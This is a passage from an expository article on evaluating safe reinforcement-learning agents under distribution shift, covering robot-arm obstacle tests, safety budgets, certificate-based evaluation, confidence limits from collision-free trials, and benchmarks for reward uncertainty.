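At the training radius, the difference is not statistically significant, so the two rewards would have looked equally good in a test with familiar obstacles. However, the minimum gap between agent and pillar averaged about 10 mm with the contact penalty alone and 48 mm with the extra penalties. Because the agents could not see the pillars, they followed the same path whatever the radius, and a pillar 25 mm wider closed the smaller gap but not the larger one.

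Task success alone would not have revealed the failure, because the simulated arm can pass through the pillars and still reach its target. With the widest pillars, agents with only the contact penalty collided in 90% of episodes but nearly always reached the goal.

Weihing and Eivazi trained groups of robot arms that could observe a spherical obstacle, using a different fixed obstacle radius for each group. They then tested several of the groups on an obstacle with a radius of 10 cm. The last column gives the remaining episodes, which are roughly the timeouts.

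| Radius in training | Reached target without collision | Hit obstacle | Hit itself | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | 84.4% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 10 cm | 82.6% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| 30 cm | 80.3% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 11.7% |

Agents trained with the largest obstacle (30 cm) hit the test obstacle half as often as those trained with the smallest (2.5 cm), but reached the target slightly less often. Most of the episodes that no longer ended in a collision timed out instead. The 30 cm group does best on obstacle collisions alone and the 2.5 cm group on safe success, although the differences in safe success are not much larger than the variation between training runs.

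The same researchers found a much larger effect when they changed the arm's workspace. An agent trained in a small cube in front of the robot reached every target there. Across the robot's full range, without any obstacle, the agent reached 4% of targets, and the robot hit itself in 63% of episodes.

### Safety budgets and unseen patients

Not all safety measures count collisions. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated diabetes treatment, covering three types of diabetes and three age groups. One of their measures was time in range, the share of time for which a patient's blood glucose stays within a target range. Policies that met the safety requirements in training often violated them for unseen patients.

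The researchers then added a filter that used a learned model of the patient to reject unsafe actions. It improved time in range by 13–14% for strong algorithms. Like a collision rate per minute, time in range does not measure the severity of a violation, since a slightly high reading counts the same as a dangerous one. The study therefore also reports a clinical risk index and how much glucose levels vary.

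Many safe-learning methods instead give each episode a *safety budget*, a limit on the total cost the agent may incur. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) require the average cost over all test episodes to stay within the budget. Their filter compares each action's predicted future cost with the remaining budget. After brief experience in the new task, the filter increased return in four of five benchmarks and matched or lowered average cost in all five.

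An agent can meet a limit on average cost and still incur a very high cost in some episodes. With a budget of 10, an agent that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 90 in the tenth meets the requirement because its average is 9, but its CVaR of cost over the worst 10% of episodes is 90.

### Checking each step against a certificate

A success rate does not show where an agent went wrong. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, address this with a *certificate*, a function that gives each state a number for each task. The number must never be negative along successful demonstrations, and it must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the goal. It must be negative in unsafe states. The number at the start of each new task must also be lower than the number at the end of the previous one.

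If a function meets these conditions exactly, every demonstration must reach its goal safely. For example, if the value starts at 10, cannot become negative, and falls by at least 0.5 per step until the goal is reached, the demonstration must reach the goal within 20 steps.

The researchers train a neural network to approximate such a function from four or five tasks. They then run other agents on 6 to 15 unseen tasks and count the states that violate the conditions. Agents with fewer violations solved more of these tasks. A stationary agent would score badly on this measure because the certificate's value would not fall.

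The guarantee covers only the demonstrations, so a low violation count in a new task is evidence of good behaviour but not proof. Part of the correlation with success follows from the scoring, which counts every step after a collision as a violation. Only the starting points and goals change between tasks, so the experiments do not show whether a certificate would still work if the obstacles moved.

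### What 50 trials without a collision show

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a collision. The 95% upper limit on its true collision rate is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent completes n trials without a collision, the 95% upper limit on its true collision rate is close to 3/n for large n. If the true rate were above this limit, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all n trials without a collision.

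| Trials without a collision | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 50 collision-free episodes of AEGIS are therefore compatible with a true collision rate of almost 6%. Tests on physical robots are usually smaller. *SafeDojo* reports ten real trials per task, and its policy safely moved a bowl to a plate in nine of the ten. The 95% interval for the true rate of safe success runs from about 55% to almost 100%.

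Comparing two agents takes even more data. If their true collision rates are 1% and 2%, a researcher needs about 2,300 episodes with each to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The episodes must also represent the layouts that the agents will meet, because thousands of episodes without hitting one obstacle are weak evidence that an agent will avoid an obstacle elsewhere.

Testing an agent in more episodes reduces sampling error, but it does not measure how much the results would change if the agent were retrained with a different random seed. Weihing and Eivazi tested each agent in 4,096 episodes, which reduces the sampling error for a success rate of 82.6% to about 0.6 percentage points. The reported variation across five seeds was 2.7 points.

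Averages over seeds can also hide differences between agents. Hao tried to create a safety margin by making the penalty for contact 50 times larger. With the widest pillars, safe success averaged 18% over ten agents, but two of them scored at least 50%. A researcher who had trained only one agent might have concluded that the larger penalty worked.

### Which benchmarks test reward uncertainty

Most of these benchmarks test whether an agent can apply a known reward in a new situation, and few leave the agent uncertain about the reward.

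| Benchmark | What changes after training | Do the training rewards leave the new situation's value open? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Gridworlds*, distributional shift | Position of lava | No, lava already has a penalty |
| Procgen, usual protocol | Level, from the same generator | No |
| Safety Gymnasium, standard tasks | Layout, from the same generator | No, contact has a known cost |
| Wibowo and colleagues' grid | One of five parts of the task | Only briefly, as the agent keeps receiving rewards |
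| SafeLIBERO, as used in *SafeDojo* | Position of obstacles | No, training includes labelled collisions |
| Hao; Weihing and Eivazi | Size of obstacles | No, collisions already lower the return |
| Simulated diabetes patients | Patient | No, the safety requirements are known |
| CoinRun with moved coins | Position of the coin | Yes |
| Lavaland | A new terrain | Yes |
| Driving grid world | Obstacles on the road | Yes |

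Four of the eight tasks in *AI Safety Gridworlds* also score the agent with a function it never sees, because its reward is deliberately incomplete. The distributional shift task does not use a hidden function.

A researcher scoring an agent under reward uncertainty has to decide what the unfamiliar situation is really worth, and this choice can determine the ranking. In the earlier example with ten reward hypotheses, driving on earned 3 if the obstacle was harmless and −3 if it was not, while avoiding it always earned 1. If the obstacle is harmful in 20% of a benchmark's layouts, the car that drives on averages 1.8 and beats the cautious car. If it is harmful in half of them, driving on averages 0 and the cautious car wins. Lavaland counts only contact with lava, which favours caution, and the driving grid world assigns no value to collisions on the road. A fairer test would include harmless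 and harmful versions of the same unfamiliar object and report their results separately.
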